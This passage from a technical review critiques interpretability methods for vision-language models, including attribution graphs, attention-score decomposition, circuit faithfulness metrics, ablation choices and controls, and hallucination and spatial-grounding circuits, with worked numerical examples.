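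The researchers then ask which kind of feature is better at finding the image patches behind a word in a caption. They score each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the word's logit along the feature's direction, and add up the scores at each patch. Then they remove the top 1, 5 or 10 patches and measure how much the word's probability falls. They conclude that transcoders pick more relevant patches with larger and more stable effects. This conclusion rests on example images, and the paper gives no average over the captions and no comparison with random patches.

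The two maps should also differ little, because adding up the features' scores undoes the split into features. Suppose the MLP output at a cat token is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). If one dictionary splits the output into features that contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1), their scores are 1.0 and 0.2. If another uses a single feature that contributes (2, 1), its score is 1.2. The patch gets 1.2 either way. If the researchers add signed scores, as in their formula, and use the same gradient for both methods, the maps can differ only through reconstruction errors and constant terms. The comparison is then weak evidence of which features are better. Removing single features and counting how often the right word changes would be more informative.

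**Irrelevant images.** As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" The patches that transcoders ranked highest had no visible connection to the answer, and removing them barely changed the answer's probability. This evidence also comes from examples. The removal test can't fail here, because removing patches won't change an answer that doesn't depend on the photograph. The graphs are better evidence, since they show hardly any connection between the image and the answer, as expected. The researchers didn't run the control on SAEs, so it doesn't show that transcoders are more selective.

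**Hallucinations.** The best quantified result compares the shapes of the graphs for hallucinated and correct answers. The researchers traced 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The researchers measured five properties of each graph: average path length, how many layers the paths span, how many tokens they span, how evenly activity is spread over the features, and the most active feature's share. Paths spanned an average of 64.5 tokens for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones. The other differences were small.

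A classifier using these five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Random guessing should average 0.50, but the random baseline scored 0.55, which shows how noisy the test is. With only 50 correct answers, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the classifier's AUC at about 0.59 to 0.77, so there is probably some signal, but it is weak.

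It may also not be a signal about grounding. The distance between tokens depends on the length of the question and answer, so a comparison with a classifier that uses only length is necessary. None of the five numbers measures how much of the answer comes from the image. The share of influence that starts at image tokens would measure this more directly.

Damianos and colleagues also checked how many words activate each feature. Only 4 of the 40,960 features fired for a single word, and about half fired for 21 to 100 words. They conclude that the features are not monosemantic. This test is too strict, since a good "animal" feature should fire for "cat", "dog" and many other words. The 45 features that fired for all 2,413 words are harder to defend as monosemantic.

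### Replacement models for vision encoders

In both Gemma 3 studies, the graph starts at the image tokens entering the language model, so it can't explain how the encoder produced them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits inside vision encoders. It uses SAE features from the residual stream at every layer and links features in neighbouring layers with attribution patching. The method starts from the features that matter most for the image's class and works backwards, keeping the earlier features with the strongest edges to those already chosen.

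They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit (%) | Supervised encoder | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features ranked by total influence | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features ranked by edges to chosen features | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
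| Neurons, with edges and corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Correcting the noisy gradients helps more than the choice of ranking, especially in CLIP. SAE features also make much better circuits than neurons.

Averaging each feature over all the patches made this practical by reducing the calculation to a few seconds per image, but it also removed the information about location that grounding needs. If a "cat" feature has an activation of 2 on 40 of 196 patches, its average is 0.41 wherever the cat is. The circuits can still contain features for position. In one, a feature that fires on the left side of objects gets its input from earlier features for particular parts of the image. To explain a bounding box, though, the graph would have to keep the patches separate, at least for the object and its surroundings.

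### The frozen-attention problem

For grounding, the main gap in an attribution graph comes from freezing attention. In the worked edge, the virtual weight of 0.3 includes an attention weight of 0.6 from the last text token to the cat. If the attention weight had been only 0.1, the edge would have been 2.0 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 instead of 0.6. The graph shows that information about fur moved from the cat to the answer, but not why the head attended to the cat instead of the pillow.

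Ameisen and colleagues give a text example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces this answer to the letter B beside the right option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They report many prompts for which this omission makes their graphs essentially useless.

Visual questions are likely to be among the worst cases for attribution graphs, because the graphs leave out how heads such as Qwen3-VL's binding and relay heads steer the gaze heads. For "What is the letter inside the star?", a graph would probably show the letter moving from the star's panel to the answer and give the word "star" little or no role, even though replacing "star" with "heart" would change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed in their validation experiments, so a graph could pass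 those tests and still omit the step that selects the region.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

A head's queries and keys are linear functions of residual vectors, which an SAE can write as sums of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to split the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

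$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \left(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the token it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

Suppose the question is "Which animal is on the bed?" At the last text token, an "asks about an animal" feature has an activation of 2.0. At a cat token, an "animal" feature has an activation of 1.5. The head's weight for this pair of features is 0.8, so the pair adds 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the cat token's attention score. At a pillow token, a "fabric" feature has an activation of 2.0, and the weight for its pair with the question feature is −0.1, so that pair adds 2.0 × 2.0 × (−0.1) = −0.4 to the pillow token's score. If everything else is equal, the cat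 token's score is 2.8 higher, so it gets about 16 times as much attention as the pillow token.

The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. This is difficult with transcoders because two features several layers apart can be connected through a huge number of sequences of heads. The researchers therefore use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The disadvantage is that the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear.

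One of their examples resembles a question about an image. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The answer to the yellow prompt changed to "No" when the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in only these heads' queries. A vision-language model might compare the word "black" with the cat's image tokens in a similar way.

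Kamath and colleagues' examples are all text prompts. Two related methods also come from work on language models. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional features that make a head attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the joint query-key space into interpretable parts, including some for binding.

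The formula would also work for image tokens, since they have residual vectors too, but the SAEs would have to represent both image and text tokens well at every layer. Many models also use rotary position encoding, so some of what makes a head attend to "the cat on the left" may not appear in any feature. Finally, the method explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of hundreds of other image tokens.

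The experiment would be easier in LLaVA-1.5, where the image tokens' keys don't depend on the question. Suppose a head attends to the cat for "What is on the bed?" and to a painting for "What is on the wall?" Only the query can change the difference between the image tokens' scores. An experimenter could list the query features that differ between the two questions, find those that favour the cat's keys over the painting's, and swap only those features in the head's query. If the head's attention moves to the painting, those features explain why it attended to the cat.

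## Testing whether the circuit explains the behaviour

A ranked list of heads or an attribution graph is a hypothesis about which parts of a model produce its answer. The direct test is to switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the model still answers the same way. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts the model uses, and the result also depends on how the experimenter switches components off.

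### Faithfulness

Faithfulness compares three versions of the model: the full model, the circuit alone, and an "empty" model in which every component is off. If $M$ is the measure of the behaviour, then

$$F = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{empty}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{empty}}}$$

For the bedroom photograph, let $M$ be the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". Suppose $M$ is 4.0 in the full model, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 0.5 in the empty model. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. We subtract the empty model's score because that model may already favour "cat". If its score were 3.0 instead of 0.5, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.3.

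Nikankin and colleagues count a circuit as sufficient if its faithfulness exceeds 0.8. They switch off a component by replacing its activation with the one from another prompt that has a different answer. With every component switched off, the model behaves roughly as it would on that other prompt, so it favours the wrong answer and its score is negative. If this score is −4 and the full model's is 4, a circuit that scores 0, favouring neither answer, has a faithfulness of 0.5. Reporting accuracy as well makes faithfulness easier to interpret.

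An average faithfulness score can also hide a poor match between the circuit and the model. Faithfulness goes above 1 when the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, so scores of 0.4 on half the photographs and 1.6 on the rest average to a perfect 1. A circuit could also average 0.8 by scoring 0.95 on large objects and 0.35 on small ones, if a quarter of the objects are small. Such differences occur in text models. Sun found that Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at addition could change by more than 20 percentage points depending on which of the two numbers was longer, and that the important connections changed too.

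### Completeness, minimality and backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested their circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. The circuit has 26 attention heads in 7 groups, and they tested it for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They concluded that the tests supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

A circuit is complete if removing the same components from it and from the full model has the same effect on both. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the circuit adds another 2. Head B is a backup that adds nothing while A is present and 1.8 when A is removed. A circuit that includes A but not B scores 4.0, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing A lowers the full model's score only to 3.8, because B then adds 1.8, but lowers the circuit's score to 2.0. This gap of 1.8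 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit is minimal if every component makes a difference, at least when some of the others are missing. Removing B alone from the circuit changes nothing, but removing it after A lowers the score from 3.8 to 2.0, so B belongs in the circuit. The experimenter should drop any component that makes no difference in any combination.

Removing heads from the full model one at a time would show an effect of only 0.2 for A and 0 for B, although together they contribute 2. A backup route masked the effect of the gaze heads in Qwen3-VL in the same way. Testing every combination is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. A compromise is to remove whole groups of heads with similar roles, along with some random subsets.

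### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

An experimenter can switch off a head by setting its output to zero, replacing it with the head's average output, or replacing it with the head's output on a different input (resampled ablation).

These can disagree even for one head. Suppose head P writes 6 for photographs of cats and 4 for photographs of dogs, and head Q writes 5 for every photograph. Half the photographs show cats, and each unit a head writes adds 1 to the logit difference between "cat" and "dog". The table shows how much the logit difference falls on a photograph of a cat.

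| Head | Set to zero | Replaced with its average | Replaced with its output for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 6 for cats, 4 for dogs | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Q: always 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 1.5, zero ablation keeps both heads, mean ablation keeps neither and resampled ablation keeps only P. Zero ablation correctly shows that the answer depends on Q's output, but Q carries no information about the photograph. Resampled ablation has a larger effect on P than mean ablation because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. Resampled ablation has no effect if the other photograph also shows a cat.

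*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows how much these choices matter for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Resampled ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when the experiment ablated whole components rather than the connections between them. Averaging over more prompts raised the score. The version that specified both connections and token positions matched the original hypothesis most closely, yet its median faithfulness was well over 100%.

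A faithfulness of 0.8 means little unless the researcher also says how they ablated everything outside the circuit and whether they removed components or connections. It helps to test a circuit with both mean and resampled ablation, because a circuit that passes only one may depend on the ablation method.

### Controls

A large effect can have several uninteresting explanations, and different controls rule out different ones.

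- **Random heads from the same layers** show whether removing that many heads at that depth would do the same damage anyway. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, instead compared their most important heads with the heads whose measured effects were closest to zero, which is a much easier comparison to win. It also helps to draw several random sets. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would do more damage than all of 19 random sets only one time in 20.
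- **Held-out images** show whether the chosen heads scored well by luck. In their study of hallucination, Liu, Zhong and colleagues used 1,000 questions to find components, another 100 to decide how strongly to suppress them, and another 400 to measure the result.
- **Questions that don't need the image** have two uses. Asking the test questions with a blank image shows how many the model can guess, which matters because, as Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, argue, evaluations often confuse such guesses with spatial reasoning. Asking for a sum such as 20 + 30 after removing the heads shows whether the removal damages the model in general.
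- **The format of the output** shows whether the model can still express an answer. Suppose removing some heads lowers box accuracy from 80% to 20%, but half of the outputs are no longer valid boxes. Among the valid ones, 40% are correct, so a large part of the loss may come from formatting. For yes/no questions, the experimenter should check whether the model has started to give the same answer every time.
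- **A self-patch and a random donor** check the patching itself. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, used both. Copying an activation onto itself should change nothing, so any change points to a bug. Copying an activation from an unrelated input shows whether any disturbance would flip the answer. This is a real risk with yes/no questions, where a patch can produce the right answer just by weakening a habit of saying "yes".
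- **A second model** shows whether the circuit is a quirk of one network. This usually requires a new search, because the same head numbers rarely mean anything in another model unless both started from the same language model.
- **Natural photographs** show whether a circuit found on synthetic images depends on their tidy layout. In Qwen3-VL, for example, the gaze heads found with letters hardly worked for small drawings of objects.

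### The same task with an image and with text

Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know how much of a visual circuit is specific to images. They built five tasks, each with matched image and text versions. The tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming an object's colour from its position, recalling facts, and judging sentiment. In the counting task, the model gets either a picture of the objects or a list of their names and answers the same question about them, such as how many bananas there are.

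For each version in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, they ranked components with the gradient-based method described earlier and chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. They then divided each circuit into three groups of components, which act at the image or text data, at the question, and at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

The overlap score is IoU applied to sets of components, adjusted so that random circuits of the same size score 0 and identical circuits score 1. If two circuits have an IoU of 0.3 and random ones have 0.1, the adjusted overlap is (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.22. Across the tasks and models, the visual and textual circuits had an average overlap of only 18%.

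| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | After swapping in the other version's components |
|---|---|---|
| Image or text data | near 0 | faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | faithfulness stays high |
| Last token | 38% | faithfulness stays high |

The swaps show that different components can do the same job. At the question positions, the text circuit's components can replace most of the visual circuit's, although only 12% of them overlap. A circuit with high faithfulness is therefore one set of components that works, and another set might work equally well. For the same reason, low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that the model solves the tasks in different ways.

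The text circuit's components work no better than random ones at the image tokens, so the model processes these tokens in a way specific to images. Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens become more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers. By then, much of the information has already moved to the question and answer tokens.

To test whether this delay lowers accuracy, they ran the model once, saved the image tokens' vectors from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This method, which they call back-patching, raised accuracy on the visual tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between the visual and textual versions. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment. Without the Pixtral sentiment result, the average gain would be about 3.7 points.

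Some of the gain could come from searching for the best layers. The search covered every source layer in the upper half of the model and every destination layer in the lower half, with windows of one, three or five layers, which gives nearly 600 combinations in a 28-layer model. If the same questions were used to choose the best combination and to score it, it would probably show some improvement by chance.

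As a control, the researchers applied back-patching to the text versions, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, since extra computation alone should help text too. But the models were already more accurate on text, which left less room for improvement. A fairer comparison would use text questions as hard for the model as the visual ones.

### Visual evidence and unsupported answers

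A model's false answers, such as reporting a cat on an empty bed, also come from components inside it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues searched five models from four families for components that favour such answers and components that carry visual evidence. They used POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and chose the version whose absent objects commonly occur with the objects shown.

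The researchers corrupted the image tokens with noise, then restored one attention layer or MLP layer at a time. If restoring a component helped the correct answer more on questions the model had got right than on those where it had hallucinated, they assigned the component to the "visual grounding pathway". If it helped more on the hallucinated questions, they assigned it to the "hallucination pathway".

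They then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying its outputs by 0.25 or 0.5. The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point change in how often the model reported an absent object, first for the pathway's components and then for the same number of random ones.

| Model | Attention and MLP layers | Grounding pathway | Hallucination pathway | Change, hallucination pathway | Change, random components |
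|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 | −4.4 | +1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 | −2.0 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 | −14.0 | +7.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 | −10.0 | +0.7 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 | −6.5 | not tested |

Hallucinations fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Because the researchers measured these changes on new questions, they are good evidence that the selected components affect how often the models hallucinate. The result for LLaVA is the weakest. Weakening all 30 components lowered its accuracy by 9 points, so the researchers weakened only the top ten, and hallucinations fell from 5% to 3%. If half of the 400 test questions concern absent objects, this means a drop from 10 wrong answers to 6.

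The method also narrows the search much less than a list of 20 heads would, because its pathways together include 36% of the attention and MLP layers in Qwen3-VL and 75% in LLaVA.

The components of a pathway are partly redundant. Restoring them all at once had, on average, only 32% of the sum of their separate effects. At that ratio, five components that each raise the logit difference by 1 would together raise it by 1.6 instead of 5. This redundancy helps explain why halving the grounding pathway's outputs changed accuracy by at most 2 points in every model, while setting them to zero reduced accuracy to 50 or 51%, which is chance. An experimenter who only halved the outputs might have concluded that the pathway was unnecessary.

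Liu, Zhong and colleagues argue that the two pathways have separate roles, because partially suppressing one reduces hallucinations with little loss of performance, while completely removing the other, the grounding pathway, destroys performance. The contrast is much less clear when both are suppressed by the same amount. Halving the grounding pathway in InternVL3-14B also reduced hallucinations, from 20% to 8%, and slightly raised accuracy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if that pathway supported grounding, although the test used only 100 questions and the fall may be just six answers.

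Completely removing the pathway reduced accuracy to 50% and hallucinations to zero in four of the five models, as would happen if the models never answered "yes". The result therefore doesn't show whether the components carry visual evidence or whether the models need them to answer "yes" at all. Removing the same number of random components from nearby layers would show how much of the damage is specific to the pathway.

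The researchers also infer that non-visual expectations take over the grounding components when a model hallucinates, because restoring these components makes the hallucinated answer more likely. But restoring a component tends to bring back the clean run's answer, whether it was right or wrong. One could show that a component carries visual evidence by patching its activations from a photograph containing an object into the run on a copy without the object, using only pairs where the model answers correctly for both images.

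**Transfer to other questions.** On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the same components and settings reduced errors about relations between objects by 36 to 47% in three of the five models. Errors about attributes such as colour fell by 17% and 23% in two models and hardly changed in the rest. The paper concludes that the circuit transfers to relations but not to attributes, but the difference between three models and two is small.

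The researchers found a similar broad layout across models, with grounding components in middle to late layers and hallucination components mostly in early layers or at either end of the network. They infer this similarity from tests that found no significant difference between models, which is weak evidence with so few components. The detailed layer profiles hardly matched, even between the two sizes of InternVL3.

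### Do spatial answers need object localization?

A model that correctly says the cup is to the left of the plate may have first located both objects precisely, or it may have used a rough impression of the layout. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* tests this with 614 photographs from the What's Up benchmark, each showing two objects. One object (the target) is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other (the reference). The model has to write a bounding box for each object and, separately, choose the relation from four options.

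The researchers replaced the tokens on one object with an average image token. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with boxes scored as in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' study.

| Tokens replaced | Target box (%) | Reference box (%) | Relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and one ring around it | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
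| Reference and one ring around it | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random, as many as the target and its ring | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |

They conclude that the model needs to ground the objects roughly but doesn't need their exact bounding boxes. The evidence comes almost entirely from this model. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8% on relations before any tokens were replaced, which is no better than guessing among four options, so replacing tokens could hardly lower its accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 40.2%.

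The results for Qwen show that it can choose the right relation when it can't write an accurate box. They don't show how much location information the choice requires, because each test hides only one object. In a photograph of two objects side by side, seeing the cup on the left is enough to answer "left". The block of identical vectors may also reveal where the hidden object was. A much stronger test would hide both objects by replacing their tokens with tokens from a copy of the photograph in which the objects are erased. Using photographs in which both objects are on the same side would also make the test much stronger.

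Attention knockout gives better evidence that some grounding is necessary. When the researchers stopped the text from attending to the objects' tokens at every layer, box-writing and relation accuracy both fell sharply, more than when they blocked random tokens. The relation answer therefore depends on information from the objects.

They also trained probes to recover each image token's row and column. In Qwen, the probes worked best around layer 10, while the logit lens began to show the correct relation only after layer 19. This order is consistent with a model that represents positions first and computes relations later, but it doesn't show that the model uses the positions to compute the relations.

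To compare the heads used for writing boxes and for judging relations, the researchers patched each head between photographs and copies with the target removed, using up to 50 photographs per model. The two tasks shared only two or three of their top ten heads, and three to seven of their top 50. About two or three of the top 50 would be shared by chance, so the two lists are nearly unrelated beyond the first few heads. Yet removing the most important heads for boxes also greatly reduced relation accuracy. Either the few shared heads matter a great deal, or patching heads one at a time missed others that both tasks need. Removing only the shared heads, and then only the unshared ones, would distinguish these possibilities.

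### Language grounding in robot control

The same distinction between influence and correct use appears in models that control robots. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They changed the instructions and patched each layer's attention output in the part of the model that generates movements. This shows which layers respond to language, but doesn't isolate a circuit.

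Reversing a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right", produced the largest estimated effects in early layers. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had much less effect. But the researchers scored every movement against the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly followed the reversed instruction would score badly. They therefore claim only that language influences the movements. Testing whether the models understand the instructions would require scoring each movement against the correct one for the changed instruction.

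Gradient estimates need checking in each new model. In the same study, their correlation with the true patching effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 in π0.5.

### The least evidence for each claim

The table lists common claims and the weakest evidence that would support each one. Every test should use images that were not used to find the components.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| "This head attends to the object" | Its attention follows the object across many images and moves when the question names a different object, after excluding attention sinks |
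| "The image tokens contain the object's position" | A probe recovers the position on new images |
| "This head carries the object's position" | Patching it between photographs that differ only in position changes the answer accordingly, and a random donor doesn't |
| "This head is needed" | Removing it does more damage than removing random heads from the same layer, and the output format survives |
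| "This head is not needed" | Removing it has no effect, even together with its likely backups |
| "Head A acts through head B" | Patching A changes the answer, and holding B's input from A fixed cancels the change |
| "This circuit suffices" | It has high faithfulness under a stated type of ablation, and random circuits of the same size don't |
| "This circuit is complete" | It responds like the full model when the same components are removed from both |
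| "The circuit explains grounding in general" | It passes these tests on natural photographs and for different kinds of question, and a new search finds a similar circuit in a second model |
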